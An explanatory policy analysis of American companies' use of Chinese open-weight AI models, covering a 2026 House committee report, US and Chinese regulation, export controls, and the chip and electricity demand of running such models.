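On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The investigation, which began in April, also examined whether US policy gives companies an affordable American alternative, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). The case studies were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. In the parts of the report that Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reviewed, the committees did not accuse the three companies of breaking the law.

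The case studies offer rare evidence of self-managed use, which routing platforms do not record. Airbnb runs customized Qwen models on American servers. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 in computing and operation. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer, so developers' revenue would not reflect this use.

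These workloads may need little hardware, which suggests that companies can depend heavily on open-weight models without using much of the world's computing capacity. If each of Airbnb's summaries took 11,000 tokens, like the law firm's, and the model had 27 billion weights, the daily work would need about 6 H100s at 30 percent utilization or 35 at 5 percent. The token count and model size are assumptions, and Airbnb would need extra chips for busy hours. DoorDash's minimum of $125,000 would rent about seven H100s for a year at $2 an hour, though its actual spending could be far higher.

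The chairmen fear that dependence. They compare Chinese models to the cheap Huawei and ZTE network equipment that small American carriers installed and that Congress later created a $5 billion program to replace. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) points out that companies can adapt, rename and pass on a model without disclosing its origin, which makes it harder to trace than equipment.

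The committees also see a risk in Chinese developers' prices, writing that state investors and subsidized computing help the developers sustain heavy losses. Subsidized prices would encourage people to use more tokens, and some of that use might end if the subsidy did. But a subsidy to the developer does not directly lower an American host's costs, because the host pays for its own chips. Airbnb benefits from getting the model for free.

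Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports proposals that include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. Another group of recommendations appears under the heading "Know What Is Running". An inventory of models would help a company remove one with a security flaw. The inventory would also have to record chip time to help electricity planners.

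The best argument for limits is security. The committees cite an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as a closed model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. They add that someone could remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing. A procurement ban that covers contractors protects the buyer from hidden flaws in a model, but it is much less useful against misuse by others, because attackers can still download the model.

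Opponents had already made their case in the open letter of July, which Nvidia and 24 other companies first signed while officials were considering a ban. James (2026) notes in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* that none of those 25 companies sold access to a closed frontier model. China's state-run *Global Times* quoted Chinese industry experts who said that the House inquiry would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The signatories and the Chinese experts both have an interest in the outcome, but the committees' finding that no American open-weight model matched the Chinese ones on price and performance supports part of the argument about costs.

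Amazon's release of Ergo, eleven days after the report came out, weakens the argument that a ban would leave companies with no capable open-weight alternative. However, Ergo's general test scores do not show whether it could replace a customized Qwen model cheaply. Running Chinese models on American servers also greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China, as the committees acknowledge.

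A ban's effect on demand for computing would depend on what replaced the banned model. If Airbnb moved to an American model of the same size, its demand for chips would hardly change. A larger closed model might need several times as much computing for each summary, and a higher price might lead the company to drop the feature.

### Nvidia's warning and federal action since

Nvidia first warned investors in May 2025 that restrictions on Chinese open models such as DeepSeek and Qwen could hurt its business, according to The Standard's *Nvidia discloses more China risks but CEO praises Trump*. It has repeated the warning since. When Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face in September 2026, it told investors that some groups were lobbying for stricter controls and that many important open models came from China, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform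 Hugging Face*. New restrictions could therefore affect both companies.

Like Nvidia's deals for open models, the warning concerns the company's own sales, not total demand for computing. It is weaker evidence than the deals because American companies list possible harms in their filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a risk can appear there even if executives think it unlikely or small. Nvidia's position has not changed with its leadership. After resigning as chief executive, Jensen Huang issued a five-page statement, which *Jensen Huang's five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia's next steps* (Ahmed, 2026) links to securing a future for open-weight AI.

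Federal action has been narrower than Nvidia feared. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found in October that the government had not imposed a general ban or put Chinese developers on the Entity List over claims that they trained their models on the outputs of American ones. Zhipu was already on the list for other reasons, but a listing restricts American exports to a company and does not stop Americans from downloading its weights.

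The U.S. defense authorization act signed in December 2025 requires the Defense Department to keep DeepSeek's AI off its systems and, with some exceptions, out of contractors' defense work. Texas and New York had already banned DeepSeek's app from state government devices in early 2025. A ban on the app does not necessarily cover DeepSeek's model weights when they run on an American server under another name.

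A 2026 executive order provides for federal vetting of the most advanced AI systems before public release, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Nvidia to spend $13 billion on Hugging Face* (2026). For an open-weight model, this review is the government's last chance to ask for changes that will reach every copy. The review can do little about models that Chinese developers release from China.

### China's rules on models and chips

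China's State Council issued its "AI Plus" guidelines in August 2025. They call for open-source projects with international influence and, separately, for better coordination of the country's computing capacity, including very large clusters and cloud services. The U.S. House Homeland Security Committee describes China's support for open models as a strategy to make other countries dependent. It quotes researchers at a state academy who wrote of combining low-cost exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". That may be one aim of the policy, but the shortage of chips also gives developers a commercial reason to publish their models.

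The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. In February 2026, it licensed small shipments of Nvidia's older H200, subject to inspection in the United States and a 25 percent tariff. Chinese officials have encouraged companies to buy domestic chips.

Chinese companies have also rented American chips in other countries. The US Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict this on November 16, 2026, and it took effect immediately. According to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026), overseas data centers that serve companies from China, Russia and several other countries must identify their end users. Sellers also face more license requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The House has passed a bill that would extend export controls to remote access more broadly.

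The rule may strengthen that commercial reason, because a developer that cannot rent chips in Malaysia needs foreign hosts even more. But having less capacity for training could also delay the developer's next model, so the rule could reduce the number of Chinese releases.

Chinese law restricts public AI services more than the publication of weights. Under measures in force since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China must follow content rules. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment and an official filing. The measures do not apply to organizations that develop the technology without offering it to the public in China. A developer could therefore publish weights for foreign users without the filing that a domestic chatbot might need, although other Chinese laws on data and technology exports may still apply.

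The House Homeland Security Committee writes that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. Such a restriction could keep future weights in China, but foreign hosts could keep running the versions they already have. Demand for chips outside China would then depend on how soon customers wanted better models and whether American or European developers published them.

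### Whether support for models includes capacity to run them

The American plan and the Chinese guidelines each cover both open models and computing, but neither gives an estimate of how many chips or megawatts wider use of open models would require. The EU covers the two subjects in separate laws and programs. In its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, the Commission proposed up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. At two kilowatts per chip, including cooling, all five would draw about one gigawatt, roughly the same as the earlier estimate for all open-weight inference worldwide, which was itself rough. But the Commission intends the gigafactories mainly for developing and training very large models, open-weight or not.

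Governments have paid for capacity to train particular open models. In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million over five years to an open-model project led by Ai2, a nonprofit research institute. If Ai2 spent all of it on renting H100s at $2 an hour, it could keep about 1,700 running for the five years. In Switzerland, the public sector supported both the training and the use of an open model. Two public universities and the national supercomputing center released Apertus in September 2025, and Swisscom, a majority state-owned telecommunications company, offered to host it commercially for business customers.

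Some Chinese cities subsidize the use of computing and AI models. In July 2025, Shanghai announced 600 million yuan (about $84 million) in vouchers for renting computing and another 300 million yuan for using AI models. The computing vouchers would cover about 4,800 H100s for a year at $2 an hour each, or more if recipients paid part of the bill. Vouchers affect demand much as a cut in sellers' margins does, by lowering what customers pay. If local data centers have no spare chips, however, the vouchers may mainly help some customers outbid others.

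California's SB 53 addresses both open-weight models and computing capacity. It provides for a state consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for safe and fair AI research, but that provision takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

### Energy rules and small deployments

Since 2024, the EU has required data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their electricity use, water use and other figures every year. The threshold corresponds to roughly 400 H100s. The table compares it with other legal thresholds and with a private cluster that can run Kimi K3.

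| Rule or example | What counts | Level | Rough equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Training operations | 10²⁵ | 16 trillion tokens at K3.1 Pro's size |
| California SB 53 | Training operations | 10²⁶ | 160 trillion tokens at K3.1 Pro's size |
| EU data-center reporting | Power of installed computing equipment | 500 kW | 400 H100s |
| China's efficiency target for new large data centers | Standard racks of 2.5 kW | 3,000 racks | 6,000 H100s |
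| Private cluster for Kimi K3 | No AI or energy threshold applies | 40 kW | 32 H100s |

Even if a thousand owners ran private K3 clusters in their own buildings, none would report anything under the EU rule. If they rented the same chips in a large data center, its operator would report the electricity use but not the models, because the form covers the building's performance and not its tenants' work. A regulator could therefore see electricity use grow without learning whether open-weight models had caused it.

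Under China's 2024 plan for greener data centers, new large sites should use no more than 25 percent more electricity than their computers alone use. The target saves power at these sites but does not cover small private servers. Virginia's and Quebec's special terms for large electricity customers also apply only to loads far larger than a private K3 cluster.

Lowering the EU threshold to 40 kilowatts would cover such clusters, along with thousands of ordinary server rooms. Most of these rooms have nothing to do with AI, and many owners do not meter them separately. Surveying a random sample of businesses would cost less and could show which models they run and for how many hours.

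### Public computing or duties on hosts

A public cluster gives people access they could not otherwise afford. If 20 universities each rented 32 H100s to run K3 privately, they would together need 640 chips and pay about $11 million a year. A national service could start with one or two clusters, fill larger batches and add chips as demand grew. Sharing would take less computing than 20 private copies, but most universities would probably never have rented one, so for them the service would mainly add new use.

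Most public supercomputers are poorly suited to serving models. Researchers apply for a fixed number of chip hours, and their jobs wait in a queue. A service that answers requests all day needs chips reserved for it, staff to keep it running and money for replacement chips after about five years. A government that pays only for training could end up with an open model that its own schools and hospitals still have to run on a foreign cloud. It could avoid this by setting aside part of the budget for inference before it funds training, or by buying tokens from several commercial hosts.

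Duties on hosts provide information or control but do not add chips. The November export rule, for example, requires overseas data centers to learn who uses their computing. It concerns customers from certain countries and, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), which cites CNN, applies to data centers that provide "significant volumes" of capacity to them. The rule places no comparable duty on an American provider that sells K3 to an American law firm. Extending identity checks to all hosts would not show a utility how much power open-weight models use.

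To help with planning, a law could require inference providers above a certain size to report each year how many chip hours each model family used in each region. Providers already track which model serves each request. The reports would contain no prompts or customer names, so they would raise far fewer privacy concerns than monitoring for misuse. Providers might object that rivals could learn their costs, but a statistics office could address this by publishing only regional totals.

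Such reports would miss private servers and foreign hosts. A public cluster could fill a small part of the gap by publishing how much chip time each model uses on the cluster. Governments that subsidize private computing could require recipients to report the same figures. Shanghai could attach this requirement to its vouchers, and the EU could attach it to time on its gigafactories. Recipients would not be typical of all users, but their records would show whether free or cheap access led them to run more work or just to stop paying another host.
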